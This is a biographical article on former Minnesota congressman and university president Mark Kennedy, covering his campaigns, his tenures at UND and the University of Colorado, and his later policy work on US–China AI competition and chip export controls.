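# Mark Kennedy: congressman, university president and strategist on US–China technology competition

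## Business career, Congress and the 2006 Senate race

Mark R. Kennedy (born 1957) is an American former corporate finance executive who represented Minnesota in the US House of Representatives as a Republican from 2001 to 2007. He later ran the Graduate School of Political Management at George Washington University (2012–2016), the University of North Dakota (2016–2019) and the University of Colorado system (2019–2021). In 2023 he became founding director of the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition, a Wilson Center programme in Washington on long-term rivalry between states, mainly the United States and China. He has continued the institute's work at New York University since September 2025.

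### Two decades in corporate finance

Kennedy trained as an accountant. Minnesota Public Radio's candidate biography, *Mark Kennedy* (2004), lists him at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from 1978 to 1981, and the Congressional Directory's *Minnesota* pages from his first term list the same job without dates. Kennedy's *CV* (2019) omits it and begins his employment history in 1983, the year he earned an MBA with distinction from the University of Michigan. He may have left the job out because most people by then remembered Andersen as Enron's auditor, or simply because it was nearly forty years old.

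From 1983 to 1987, Kennedy was director of finance at Pillsbury, the Minneapolis food company. Biographies often add that he helped Pillsbury acquire the ice cream maker Häagen-Dazs and arranged the financing for its expansion abroad. That claim seems to rest on his own account, and even his 2019 CV does not repeat it. The dates also suggest that he played a modest part in the purchase, because Pillsbury bought Häagen-Dazs in 1983, when he had just finished business school. The later financing work is more plausible.

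He then served as senior vice president and treasurer of Federated Department Stores from 1987 to 1992. The Campeau Corporation bought Federated for $6.6 billion in May 1988 and struggled under the debt from the purchase, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Campeau Says It Will Go Bankrupt If New Financing Isn't Found*. Federated filed for bankruptcy and did not emerge until 1992. *Comments on Federated's Acquisition and Bankruptcy* (Lamoureux, 1994) treats these events as a case study. Kennedy was at the company throughout, but his personal contribution is harder to establish. The claim that he helped position Federated for its later growth into Macy's again comes from Kennedy himself.

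Sources differ on Kennedy's title at ShopKo, a discount retailer, from 1992 to 1995. Kennedy gives it as senior executive vice president, while Minnesota Public Radio lists him as chief financial officer. Both list him as chief financial officer of Department 56 from 1995 to 2000. The company sold Christmas collectibles, more than 90 percent of them through about 17,500 independent gift shops, according to the company profile *Department 56 Inc*. Kennedy's CV is the only source for his appearance among "America's Top CFOs" in *Institutional Investor* magazine, which he dates to 1993.

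### Three House elections

Kennedy had never run for office when he challenged David Minge, a four-term Democrat, in 2000. Minnesota's 2nd district was then farm country, running from the western edge of the Twin Cities to South Dakota, with no city above 20,000 people. Minge looked safe because he had won 57 percent to 38 in 1998 and two earlier Republican challengers had failed to unseat him.

Kennedy campaigned for more than a year under the slogan "Kennedy Means Business". Steil (2000), in *Profile*, followed both men about two weeks before the vote. Kennedy mainly charged that in eight years Minge had sponsored no significant bill that became law. Minge answered that he cared more about sound policy than whose name was on it, and credited the work of the conservative "blue dog" Democrats for the balanced federal budget. Their positions were closer than their rhetoric implied. With crop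 and livestock prices low, both backed billions of dollars in farm relief. Kennedy wanted more farm exports to lift prices, while Minge wanted to let farmers set land aside in exchange for better federal crop loans. They also disagreed over the "marriage penalty", the extra tax that some couples pay because they are married. Minge said he would fix it too, but that the Republican plan cost $290 billion, about twice what was needed, and gave relief to couples who paid no penalty.

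Kennedy won by 138,957 votes to 138,802, according to the University of Minnesota's *U.S. House, District 02, 2000 Election*. This was the 155-vote margin that the state first certified. Some accounts give 148, which was the margin after a hand recount in which Minge gained 456 votes and Kennedy 449, as Minnesota Public Radio reported. Several hundred ballots were still in dispute when Minge's lawyers concluded that they could not close the gap, and he conceded on 12 December. Khoo (2000) noted that Kennedy was one of only two Republicans to unseat a Democratic congressman that year.

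*Minnesota's 2nd Congressional District*, Minnesota Public Radio's collection of the district's past results, partly explains how Kennedy won. The fairest comparison is with 1996, which was also a presidential year. Between the two elections, Minge's vote fell by only about 5,000, while the Republican vote rose by about 31,000 and total turnout grew by about 27,000. Minge seems to have kept most of his supporters while Kennedy found new ones. A year of campaigning might be expected to have that effect, but a stronger Republican showing at the top of the ticket would produce the same pattern. The margin was so small that almost anything could have decided the race. The Independence Party candidate, a former Republican nominee for the Senate, received fifty times as many votes as the margin between Kennedy and Minge.

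A court redrew Minnesota's districts before the 2002 election, and Kennedy's house fell just inside the new 6th, in the suburbs north of the Twin Cities, so he ran there instead of defending his old seat. Scheck (2002) found in *Focus on the 6th District* that only 15 percent of the new district came from his old one, and at a summer parade some voters asked Kennedy which party he belonged to. He did not have to face the 6th's Democratic incumbent, Bill Luther, who chose to run in the redrawn 2nd and lost.

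Kennedy's remaining opponent was Janet Robert, a Stillwater attorney. In the summer after Enron's collapse, she brought up his old job at Arthur Andersen and said that he had discovered corporate accountability only once the stock market fell. His campaign responded by citing a federal court ruling that Robert and her relatives had squeezed shareholders out of a family company at an artificially low price. She also accused him of wanting to privatise Social Security, the federal pension system. Kennedy said that he would consider personal accounts as an option and that Democrats used the word "privatisation" to frighten the elderly. Robert attacked his vote for the Bush tax cut but did not say whether she would repeal it. Kennedy won by 57 percent to 35.

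The 2004 race was closer. Kennedy's opponent, Patty Wetterling, a campaigner for missing children, had never run for office, but more than 90 percent of Minnesotans knew her name, according to Fox News' *Minnesota Match Up Pits Incumbent Against Folk Hero*. Kennedy ran an advertisement suggesting that she opposed the war in Afghanistan, which she called misleading, and the national party paid for similar ones. He won by 54 percent to 46, or about 30,000 votes, but the tone of the campaign caused him trouble in his 2006 Senate race.

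### The voting record

Kennedy first served on the Agriculture and the Transportation and Infrastructure committees. By 2004 he had joined Financial Services and no longer listed Agriculture, a change that fit his move from a farm district to a suburban one.

His most consistent cause was trade. He argued that open foreign markets would raise local farm incomes. He voted for fast-track authority, under which Congress may approve or reject a president's trade agreements but not amend them, and for the Central America Free Trade Agreement, which passed the House in 2005 by 217 to 215. He also voted in 2001 to continue normal trade relations with China, a vote he later regretted.

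Kennedy supported the Bush tax cuts, the 2003 law that added prescription drugs to Medicare (federal health insurance for older people), and the spending reductions of the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005. The tax cuts and spending reductions are both defensible as fiscal conservatism, but the drug benefit fits less well because it was a large new entitlement without matching revenue. His record on social issues was more consistent. He called himself "100% pro-life", voted for the ban on what its sponsors called partial-birth abortion, and voted to sustain President Bush's veto of a bill expanding embryonic stem cell research, though he co-sponsored other stem cell bills. His opponents in Colorado used his House votes against him in 2019.

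Kennedy also claimed a bipartisan record, writing that he led bills with twenty members of the opposing party and wrote bills that more than half of that party co-sponsored. He did have these partners, but co-sponsoring a bill takes almost no effort and doesn't show that the bill became law. The Fair Care for the Uninsured Act, which he led with Dan Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, proposed a tax credit to help people without health insurance buy it. The idea had supporters in both parties, but the bill never became law. Congress also did not give the president the line-item veto that Kennedy sponsored, which would have let a president strike single items from a spending bill. These bills would not count as achievements by the standard Kennedy had set for Minge in 2000, though that standard was harsh for a junior member, as Minge had said.

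Congressional Quarterly calculated that Kennedy supported the president's position 92 percent of the time. Kennedy disputed the method, saying it covered only about one vote in ten. As examples of disagreement with the White House, he cited his vote against the No Child Left Behind education law and his opposition to oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. But in December 2005 he voted for a defence bill that authorised the drilling, Minnesota Public Radio reported. He argued that a member should not hold up a whole bill over one bad part. He gave the same reason for supporting spending bills that contained Alaska's "bridge to nowhere" and an indoor rainforest in Iowa, after first voting to strip such items out. This position is reasonable, but it also means that his objections seldom led him to vote against his party.

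### The race against Amy Klobuchar

Senator Mark Dayton, a Democrat, announced his retirement in 2005, and Kennedy entered the race for his seat early. Republicans considered it one of their best chances to gain a seat. The Democrats chose Amy Klobuchar, the elected prosecutor of Hennepin County, whose fundraising had driven several rivals out before the primary.

Kennedy at first distanced himself from Bush. His television advertisements in July stressed his work with Democrats, but MPR News pointed out in *Kennedy's second ad* (2006) that he voted with the president about 90 percent of the time. By August he had also raised more than $1.5 million with help from the White House. Klobuchar replied that he had boasted of his closeness to Bush in earlier campaigns and was now promoting his independence.

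In October 2006 Kennedy abruptly made Iraq the centre of his campaign, while Republicans elsewhere were gradually distancing themselves from the war. His staff had not yet adjusted to the change. MPR News observed in *In Sync* (2006) that his website still listed Iraq next to last among the issues, well below traffic congestion and the outdoors.

The 15 October debate on NBC's *Meet the Press*, which Minnesota Public Radio rebroadcast in *Meet the Candidates* (2006), contains the fullest statement of both positions. The moderator, Tim Russert, quoted Kennedy's 2003 description of the trend in Iraq as very positive. Kennedy granted that he might have been "a little bit optimistic", then pointed to 300,000 trained Iraqi troops and a unity government. Asked whether he would still have voted for the war knowing that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he stood by his vote: "We acted on the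 information that we knew at the time." He wanted troops home as soon as commanders were sure that "the terrorists can't win", and argued that publishing a timetable would let the enemy know how long to wait. Russert reminded him that in February he had predicted a significant withdrawal within the year, and Kennedy conceded that he had been wrong about the number.

Klobuchar had opposed the war from the beginning. She called it a civil war that more American troops could not settle, ruled out permanent bases, and wanted to move some forces to neighbouring countries such as Kuwait while diplomacy continued. Her own forecasts had also proved too optimistic. She had called for bringing a significant number of troops home in 2006 and had hoped the vast majority would be out by 2007, but by mid-October she was saying that one had to be reasonable. Kennedy pressed her on this, and Russert read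 out a March interview in which she had agreed that commanders should simply be told to withdraw. She replied that she would listen to commanders but that the direction had to come from Washington. Her shifting timetable was probably Kennedy's best line of attack, but he diluted it by moving within minutes to body armour, wiretaps, the treatment of detainees and Minneapolis's murder rate.

Their disagreement over taxes was more conventional. Klobuchar proposed restoring Clinton-era rates for the top 1 percent of earners, which she said would raise $56 billion, and closing offshore tax shelters, which she said would raise another $70 billion. With her other estimated savings, the plan totaled about $168 billion. She put the deficit at $250 billion, so she was still relying on measures she had not priced, such as cuts to oil subsidies. Kennedy said higher taxes would fall on small businesses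 and undo the creation of six million jobs. He proposed reducing the deficit through spending restraint and the line-item veto but did not estimate the savings from either.

Klobuchar won by 58.06 percent to 37.94, according to the University of Minnesota's *U.S. Senate, 2006 Election*, a margin of more than 443,000 votes. She had led by 15 points in a September poll for Minnesota Public Radio and the *Pioneer Press*, and by 21 in a *Star Tribune* poll published around the time of the debate. These numbers give little evidence that Kennedy's late focus on Iraq won him any votes.

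Press coverage at the time attributed Kennedy's difficulties to both the national climate for Republicans and Kennedy himself. The Washington Post, in *War at Forefront in Minn. Debate* (2006), presented them as an example of Republican troubles nationwide. Bush's support in Minnesota was sliding, and the pollster who measured it blamed the war. Fox News, in *Democrat Klobuchar Wins Senate Seat in Minnesota* (2006), reported on election night that Kennedy's vocal support for a strong military presence in Iraq had likely cost him votes. One banker told Fox that the war was "probably 85 percent of the issue". The two analysts who followed the debate on the radio put more weight on Kennedy himself. Tom Horner, a Republican, said that Kennedy's negative ratings were very high and hard to turn around. Bob Meek, a Democrat, traced those ratings to the attack advertisements and said that Kennedy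 was introducing himself to the whole state as the same negative figure who had run against Wetterling.

The other results that night partly support the analysts. Tim Pawlenty, the Republican governor, won re-election by about 22,000 votes, and Michele Bachmann kept Kennedy's House seat for the party, so Republicans could still win in Minnesota in a bad year. But Pawlenty, as governor, had no vote on the war, and Bachmann was running in a friendlier district. The national mood was probably enough to beat a congressman with Kennedy's record in a statewide race, but it does not fully explain a twenty-point defeat. The most likely additional causes are his decision to make the war his main issue and his reputation for attack advertising.

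## University posts in Washington, North Dakota and Colorado, 2007–2021

After losing the Senate race, Kennedy joined the consulting firm Accenture, where he led business development with retailers from 2007 to 2010. From 2007 to 2009 he sat on the Advisory Committee on Trade Policy and Negotiations, a panel of presidential appointees, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In 2008 he founded the Economic Club of Minnesota with two other former congressmen, Tim Penny and Bill Frenzel. The club hosts speeches by business and government leaders, including one in 2011 by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. In 2011 Kennedy also began teaching at Johns Hopkins University's business school, with courses on how companies deal with governments.

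### George Washington University and *Shapeholders*

In January 2012 Kennedy became director of George Washington University's Graduate School of Political Management, which trains campaign managers, lobbyists and legislative staff. The school had about 450 graduate students and only ten full-time professors, so part-time teachers taught many of its courses. Kennedy wrote in his CV that he persuaded the university to invest several million dollars in a new strategic plan, hired the school's first director of research, started two international master's degrees and more than doubled fundraising. Most of these claims come only from Kennedy, though the trade magazine *PRWeek* named the school's public relations degree the best of its kind in 2015. He also wanted the school to welcome people of every political persuasion. New members of its advisory board included Mary Landrieu, a former Democratic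 senator, and Ken Duberstein, Ronald Reagan's former chief of staff.

While there, Kennedy developed the idea behind his book *Shapeholders: Business Success in the Age of Activism* (2017). He had introduced the idea in a journal article in 2013. Companies are used to looking after stakeholders such as employees, customers and shareholders, who gain or lose with the firm. Kennedy argued that they also need to deal with "shapeholders": politicians, regulators, journalists and activists who have little stake in a company but can shape its opportunities and risks. A company has to engage these people more as a politician would, because it can't win them over with higher wages or dividends. Kennedy described his research subject as "engaging to win".

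One of the teaching cases he co-wrote in 2015 deals with Girl Scouts, cookies and palm oil, a crop that growers often clear rainforest to plant. In a dispute like this, a campaigner who owns no shares in the cookie maker and buys nothing from it can still damage its sales by linking a well-loved brand to deforestation. Social media, which Kennedy called a "megaphone" in the title of his 2013 article, makes such a campaign cheap to run. Kennedy's idea of "shapeholders" is useful but partly a new label, because some management theorists already defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a company, which would include all shapeholders.

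### The University of North Dakota

Kennedy became president of the University of North Dakota (UND) in July 2016. Within three months he faced a 5 percent cut in funding from the state, which was short of money, and a $1.4 million overspend in athletics. He also had to respond to two photographs of white students in blackface. Kennedy said that they appalled him but that free speech prevented him from punishing the students. Critics in Colorado later objected that other university presidents had disciplined students in similar cases. But UND is a public university and must follow the First Amendment, so his caution had a legal basis.

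His plan, One UND, came from a 45-member committee and set seven goals, including higher graduation rates, more online teaching and more research. Kennedy cut $16 million a year to match the lower state funding, then found another $7 million for the plan's priorities. His new budget system let colleges keep their surpluses but charged them for space that had been free. He planned to remove 52 ageing buildings and replaced the steam plant through a $93 million partnership with a private company. He also committed $10 million to hiring six computational scientists and started a research institute for drones and other autonomous systems.

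UND's four-year graduation rate rose from 28 percent in 2016 to 36 percent in 2018. Kennedy probably deserves some credit, but he put the three-year gain at 11 points, which implies that the rate was already rising before he arrived. Reported research spending grew faster, from $70 million to $103 million in one year, and UND climbed from 167th to 151st in the National Science Foundation's ranking. A 46 percent rise in one year is hard to explain by new research alone, and Kennedy acknowledged that some of it came from recording the university's own spending more accurately, though he didn't say how much.

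When Kennedy applied to Colorado in 2019, he said that UND's "diverse communities" had made the same gains in graduation as other students. Professors disputed this in the University of Colorado Faculty Council's *Report on Mark Kennedy and Ethical Misconduct* (2019), noting that in the latest year the graduation rate had fallen by 3 points for Asian students and 1 point for Native Americans. They also asked how much of the overall improvement came from lowering the number of credits a degree required. That question is fair, but their own figures on minority students mostly support Kennedy. Over two years the rate rose from 6 to 29 percent for Black students, from 8 to 25 for Hispanic students and from 4 to 15 for Native Americans. All three groups gained more than the university as a whole, though they may have been so small that a few students could change the rate substantially.

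The cuts to sports teams caused more anger than the rest of the budget. Kennedy had announced in October 2016 that no teams would be cut, according to Swimming World's *University of North Dakota Cuts Swimming and Diving Program Amid Budget Cuts*. In January 2017 he told the athletics department to find a further $1.3 million, and on 29 March UND dropped women's hockey and both swimming teams. The hockey team had several Olympians. The college hockey site USCHO reported in *North Dakota to cut women's hockey* (2017) that the players had no warning before the news began to leak, and that a potential recruit was visiting that day.

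Kennedy called the decision painful but said he had accepted the athletic director's recommendation because it allowed for "investing in championship teams in a balanced manner" for women and men (*U. of North Dakota cuts women's hockey, swimming/diving*, Coach & Athletic Director, 2017). This is a reasonable case for funding fewer teams properly, but UND kept men's hockey while dropping women's, and a lawsuit followed under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. Kennedy maintained that the cut was legal and that the university couldn't have met its obligations without it. His assurance in October had made the news harder to accept.

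His relations with donors were also poor. Ralph Engelstad, a former UND goaltender, had built the university's hockey arena, and his family's foundation remained one of UND's largest donors. UND had given up its Fighting Sioux nickname under pressure from the NCAA, the college sports association, and many fans disliked the replacement, the Fighting Hawks. When the foundation proposed a basketball court without the hawk logo, Kennedy warned in an email, quoted by InsideSources, that this could shift attitudes from "appreciation to resentment". Kris Engelstad McGarry, Ralph's daughter, denied that the logo had caused the quarrel and blamed the university's leadership. She said the foundation would give nothing while Kennedy was president.

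Kennedy traced the dispute to the nickname, which had divided the university for years before he came. But in August 2019, two months after he left, McGarry agreed to fund the arena and hockey facilities until 2030 and praised the interim president, according to the Albert Lea Tribune's *With feud over, University of North Dakota donors sign pact* (2019). The nickname hadn't changed, so she seems to have objected at least partly to Kennedy himself.

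Kennedy applied for the presidency of the University of Central Florida after 20 months at UND and didn't get it. MPR News' *Former Minn. congressman in stormy waters at UND* (2018) described the backlash, and Kennedy later accepted that the application had hurt fundraising. Donations fell from $40 million in his first year to $34.7 million in his second. In his third they stood at $33 million with two months to go, though he expected a $20 million anonymous gift to make it a record year. In February 2019 UND said he wasn't looking for another job, though the CV that the University of Colorado later published is dated 7 February 2019.

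### The Colorado search

The four-campus University of Colorado had about 67,000 students and a $4.5 billion budget, roughly ten times UND's. Voters elect its nine regents, and Republicans had controlled the board since the 1970s. The Colorado Independent (2019) reported that a recruiting firm received 160 applications and passed 28 to a 17-member committee, which sent six names to the regents. They interviewed all six over two days at an airport hotel in early April 2019. Kennedy's interview was last, on the second morning, and by that afternoon all nine regents had agreed on him. They made him the sole finalist by a 9–0 vote on 10 April and kept the other names secret.

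The agreement broke down within days, as people outside the board read his voting record in the House. Kennedy had twice sponsored a constitutional amendment to ban same-sex marriage, and he had voted to restrict abortion and stem cell research. Linda Shoemaker, a Democratic regent, said the background report had left this out and that in his interview "he sounded like a moderate Republican". Another Democrat, Jack Kroll, had looked Kennedy up beforehand and was not surprised. The university's lawyer took responsibility for any gaps in the report. Still, Kennedy's time in Congress was publicly known, and the regents could have taken another day to look into it.

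His limited experience was a stronger objection than his votes in Congress. He had no doctorate, had run one much smaller university for less than three years, and had already tried to leave it. A group of Colorado's distinguished professors expressed "grave concern" about his qualifications. One of them, the historian Elizabeth Fenn, found that UND's American Indian Studies department had gone from three tenure-track posts to one under him. Julig (2019), in *Regents vote 5-4 to confirm Mark Kennedy as president*, reported that 82.1 percent of respondents on the university's feedback form expected him to have difficulty meeting expectations. The respondents were not a random sample, but the result was lopsided enough to show real opposition.

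In an interview with CPR News (2019), Kennedy argued that the job needed someone with academic, business and political experience, and that he had all three. He cited his time as treasurer of Macy's (then Federated) as proof that he could lead an organisation of Colorado's size, although a treasurer doesn't run the company. He said that his view on same-sex marriage had changed and that he would not vote the same way again. He promised that his position on abortion would not influence research. On affirmative action, he first asked whether he could skip the question, then said that each university had to find its own way to a diverse student body.

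The Faculty Council's misconduct report appeared four days before the final vote. One charge concerned a line in Kennedy's CV about meeting "all tribal colleges" to set up joint degrees, but UND could name only one college with such an arrangement. Kennedy (2019), in *Mark Kennedy Open Letter Addressing Faculty Letter*, replied that the line described his staff's progress towards a goal. The CV named that college as the starting point, so the charge of dishonesty seems too strong.

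His answer on his political activity was weaker. Kennedy had said his nine years in academia were "starkly different" from his voting record. The council pointed out that he had been treasurer of Tim Pawlenty's campaign for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, and had later urged the party to choose Pawlenty for vice president, partly because of Pawlenty's record on abortion and marriage. Kennedy replied that he began working for the campaign before he held any administrative post. His reply did not mention the vice-presidential appeal, which he made in 2012, when he was already running the school at George Washington.

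Some people who disagreed with his old votes defended him. Nicolais, a longtime advocate of gay rights, wrote that he could not have supported Kennedy if Kennedy still held those positions, but that it was unfair to judge him on them alone. The board's chair, Sue Sharkey, told Inside Higher Ed that Kennedy would be the chief executive of a large institution and would not cast votes or run a campus. The Denver Post's editorial board said it was "a little sickened by the orchestrated opposition" to Kennedy over his party, but the headline called him "the wrong fit" for the university. Sympathetic accounts sometimes quote only the criticism of his opponents.

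The regents appointed him on 2 May 2019 by five votes to four along party lines, with Republicans in favour. Kroll, who had signed a joint statement defending the choice in April, voted no. Kennedy's contract ran through 2022 and paid $650,000 in the first year and $850,000 a year after that, plus up to $200,000 in incentives, according to CPR News' *Board of Regents Confirms Mark Kennedy as CU president* (2019). The board united again for a time after someone leaked a list of about 30 candidates, when all nine regents signed an opinion piece supporting him, according to the university newsletter's *CU Regents Express Support for President Kennedy and Bipartisan Efforts to Advance CU*.

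### Online education, the pandemic and the "Trail of Tears" remark

Kennedy's main project in Colorado was to expand online education across the four campuses. He believed that demand for on-campus degrees was falling, and he wanted to reach people universities usually miss, such as single mothers and laid-off workers in their fifties. He also called for more investment in research, and later built on this to argue that research universities decide technological leadership. The pandemic began eight months into his term and made online teaching more urgent. But the university announced key agreements for the joint online programme only in May 2021, days before his departure became public, so his presidency offers little evidence of whether the plan worked.

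The university's finances held up better during the pandemic than one might have expected. It raised $455 million in 2020, its second-best fundraising year, and kept net tuition flat. Kennedy can claim some credit, though large gifts often take years to arrange and his predecessor, Bruce Benson, had been a strong fundraiser.

On 27 August 2020, Kennedy told a faculty meeting that if the university did not get online education right, "we have a 'trail of tears' in front of us", Native News Online reported. The Trail of Tears was the forced removal of the Cherokee and other Native American nations from their land in the 1830s, in which thousands died. Boulder's Center for Native American and Indigenous Studies wrote that the phrase showed, at best, ignorance of these atrocities. The Boulder Faculty Assembly, which represents professors on the system's largest campus, endorsed the centre's statement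 50–0, with one abstention. Kennedy formally apologised, reportedly within an hour of the first complaint.

### The censure and the buyout

In March 2021 several members of the Boulder Faculty Assembly asked for a vote to censure Kennedy for "failure of leadership with respect to diversity, equity, and inclusion". The assembly's first draft, *Motion to Support CU Boulder Faculty Senate Members Call for Vote* (2021), accused him of making hurtful statements "without apologies or consequences" and of using a message about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol to promote online education. It also said he had not supported efforts to protect international students' visas. The version that passed dropped the 6 January charge and the words about apologies, but still accused him of a history of hurtful statements and said he had delayed his support for the visa efforts.

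The final version of the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Motion to Support Call for Vote of Censure of President Kennedy* (2021) kept the "Trail of Tears" remark but gave it only half a clause. Several of its other charges concerned Kennedy's decisions. His first strategic plan had placed diversity under affordability instead of making it a separate goal, and he had tried to require campuses to get his office's approval for statements on race, immigration, LGBTQ+ issues and climate change. The charge about approving statements was probably the faculty's best argument, because it concerned their university's freedom to speak as well as his choice of words.

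Kennedy's defenders pointed out that he had hired the university's first systemwide chief diversity officer, created a fund for diversity projects and overseen its first statement recognising Indigenous lands. The Colorado Springs Gazette said in an editorial, carried by Colorado Politics as *CU faculty vote against diversity* (2021), that he had arguably done more than anyone else to diversify the Boulder campus. The assembly, however, criticised the lands statement for describing genocide as "ill treatment". Many of the steps his supporters listed were real, but two years was too short to show whether they had changed much on campus.

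The assembly passed the censure on 29 April by 35 votes to 20, with one abstention. Its chair, Bob Ferry, told Diverse: Issues In Higher Education that it had never censured a president before, although earlier presidents had also been Republicans. In a May poll of all Boulder faculty, 369 voted in favour, 191 voted against and 29 abstained, according to the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *BFA Votes on Censure of President Kennedy* (2021). Those in favour made up about 63 percent of respondents but only 19 percent of the 1,967 people who received the poll. No other campus joined the censure, but the executive committee of the systemwide Faculty Council reprimanded Kennedy for his conduct towards the faculty during the process.

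Democrats had also taken control of the board in January 2021, for the first time in 40 years. On 10 May Kennedy announced that he and the regents were discussing his departure, and wrote that the board's "new makeup" had changed its focus and philosophy. Pidluzny and Lucero (2021), in *Kennedy inherited inequities*, called his removal a political act that the faculty had helped bring about. A columnist for The Colorado Sun (2021) agreed that the new majority had made his exit certain, but argued that Kennedy had been a partisan hire and had never won the trust of students or faculty.

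The change in control of the board was probably decisive. Every Democrat on the board had voted against appointing him in 2019, and the faculty could censure him but not remove him. The regents approved a $1.3 million settlement by 8 votes to 1, according to Westword's *Mark Kennedy Gets Big-Bucks Boot from University of Colorado*, so most Republicans also accepted the terms, though they didn't necessarily want him to go. He had a year or more left on his contract, and the sum was close to what he might have earned by staying.

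BizWest's *CU should learn from mistakes in Kennedy hiring* (2021) put much of the blame on the secretive search. Two George Mason University scholars had warned the regents against one in 2018, and predicted before the final vote that the next several years would not go smoothly. A more open search would have exposed the dispute over Kennedy's record before the regents committed to one candidate, though it might not have satisfied his critics. On 17 June 2021 the regents passed a resolution thanking Kennedy for his service and gave him the title of president emeritus. He left office on 1 July.

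## The Wahba Institute and the case for competing with China on AI

### From the Wilson Center to New York University

After Colorado, Kennedy became a fellow at the Wilson Center, a foreign policy research centre in Washington that Congress created in 1968. In February 2023 the centre made him founding director of its new Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition (WISC). According to the Wilson Center, the Wahba Foundation funded the institute with a multi-year gift. Sadek Wahba, an economist and infrastructure investor, chaired the steering committee. At WISC, Kennedy drew on his knowledge of trade policy from Congress and of research funding from his university posts, though he was not a China specialist.

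The institute mostly published short policy papers and held speeches and roundtables. Kennedy wrote the foreword to the Wilson Quarterly's *Strategic Competition* (2023), an issue on trade, energy, technology and space. In 2024 he warned that Chinese icebreakers could open an Arctic trade route, and in November the centre held a roundtable on joint icebreaker building by the United States, Canada and Finland, according to Kennedy's website. He has since called alliances "America's most underappreciated strategic asset", and most of his proposals on AI depend on them.

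In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Wilson Center to cut everything the law did not require, and within weeks most of its staff were on leave. WISC probably survived because its funding was private. On 25 September Kennedy announced in *Strategic Competition at NYU* (2025) that it would reopen as the Wahba Initiative for Strategic Competition, part of New York University's Development Research Institute, and thanked Wahba for his "steadfast support". At first Kennedy ran only the initiative, but by late November 2026 his title was Director of the whole institute, "including its Wahba Initiative for Strategic Competition", according to the NYU Development Research Institute.

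### The 2001 vote and the ten steps

In *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race* (2024), Kennedy begins his case on AI with his 2001 vote to maintain normal trade relations with China, which he now regrets. He had believed that trade would draw China into the international order, that the internet would help citizens hold governments to account, and that a country that restricted information could not innovate. He summed up his view of these beliefs as "Oops." He now thinks that technology has often strengthened authoritarian governments, that China wants to subvert the international order, and that closed societies can innovate.

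The vote changed little, because Congress had approved permanent trade status for China in 2000, before Kennedy took his seat, and the 2001 vote only covered the gap until China joined the World Trade Organization. His regret is also narrower than "Oops" suggests. He gave up the belief that trade and technology would make China freer, but he still thought that continued trade helped to deter a war, and he did not mention the American factory jobs that critics of trade with China usually raise.

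Several of the ten steps were domestic. Kennedy wanted companies and government to earn public trust in AI, because people are slow to adopt technology they distrust. An Edelman survey had found that only 35 percent of Americans trusted AI companies. He wanted Congress to fund the research it had authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. He also wanted the United States to keep attracting foreign scientists, since China was producing twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. He said the armed forces bought AI too slowly.

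Kennedy also backed measures to limit what China could take or control. He supported export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. He wanted a survey of every connected device that a rival could use for spying or sabotage, such as port cranes, drones and cars, and a similar review of social media platforms like TikTok. He called for separate supply chains for rare earths and electronic components, and for limits on which American data sets China could use. He had similar concerns about allies. If Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, runs much of the network in the Philippines, China might detect and disrupt American military plans there.

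Kennedy thought that none of this would work without allies. The United States had needed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking machines, and it would need South Korea to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. He also wanted allies to do more research together and to set the technical standards for AI before China did.

Kennedy's proposal to sell American technology to as many countries as possible shaped his later work. He argued on commercial grounds that sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead, and that any customer Washington turns away will buy from China and pay for Chinese research instead. But the proposal conflicts with the export controls, because chips sold widely are harder to keep from China. Kennedy discussed this conflict in the case of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had money and cheap energy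 but close ties to China. He concluded that such decisions "must be carefully weighed and continually monitored", which gives officials little guidance on how to make them.

### The quarrel with the AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited access to AI computing power by country. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips freely, more than 140 countries faced quotas, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country subject to quotas.

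Kennedy replied within days of Trump's inauguration with *America's AI Strategy* (2025), subtitled "Playing Defense While China Plays to Win". He thought the quotas insulted friends and treated very different countries alike, such as India and Tuvalu, a Pacific nation of about 10,000 people. Poland and Israel had both complained. A French cloud company could place only a quarter of its computing power in the middle countries, which included 17 members of the European Union. Kennedy counted 22 NATO members outside the top group, and although the correct number is 19, his point still holds.

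His larger worry was that the middle countries would turn to China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released its R1 model, which Kennedy said rivalled OpenAI's o1 and was free to download. He expected Chinese companies to offer such models with cloud services and subsidised equipment, and to gain foreign data in the process. He argued that the United States had made this mistake before, when it persuaded its allies to avoid Huawei but offered other countries no alternative.

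Kennedy was less hostile to controls than the essay's title suggests. He called worldwide licensing of advanced chips a sound step and wanted to keep it, along with the limits on exporting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He would have removed the quotas and geographic caps, asked companies to report where their computing power was, and given the middle countries a way to earn trusted status. He developed these ideas for the White House that March in *A Strategic Vision for US AI Leadership* (2025).

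The case for quotas is that China can rent or smuggle chips from a third country, and a licensing office will not catch every attempt. Kennedy did not really answer this case, saying only that it was "not clear" that the added security was worth the cost. The Trump administration withdrew the whole framework in May 2025, which ended the quotas but also the worldwide licensing Kennedy had wanted to keep. The quotas had addressed a real danger. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, issued a rule to stop restricted countries from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres elsewhere, a loophole Kennedy had pointed out in 2024.

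### From chips to whole systems

The Trump administration was more receptive to the other half of Kennedy's argument. In July 2025 an executive order created what became the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies put together complete AI systems for foreign buyers, and the government helps sell them. The Commerce Department asked for advice on how to run the program, and Kennedy responded that December in *America AI Exports Program Comments* (2025).

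He wanted the department to broaden its definition of the AI stack, meaning all the layers needed to run AI at scale. A country can't use a model without electricity and a network, so he would have included power supply, fibre and undersea cables. He would also have let allied companies supply parts of each package if they met American security standards, and let buyers replace one layer without losing the rest. Most of all he wanted fast, predictable financing, because Chinese competitors offer a loan and a builder as well as a product. He said the programme's success "will be determined by whether it wins installations".

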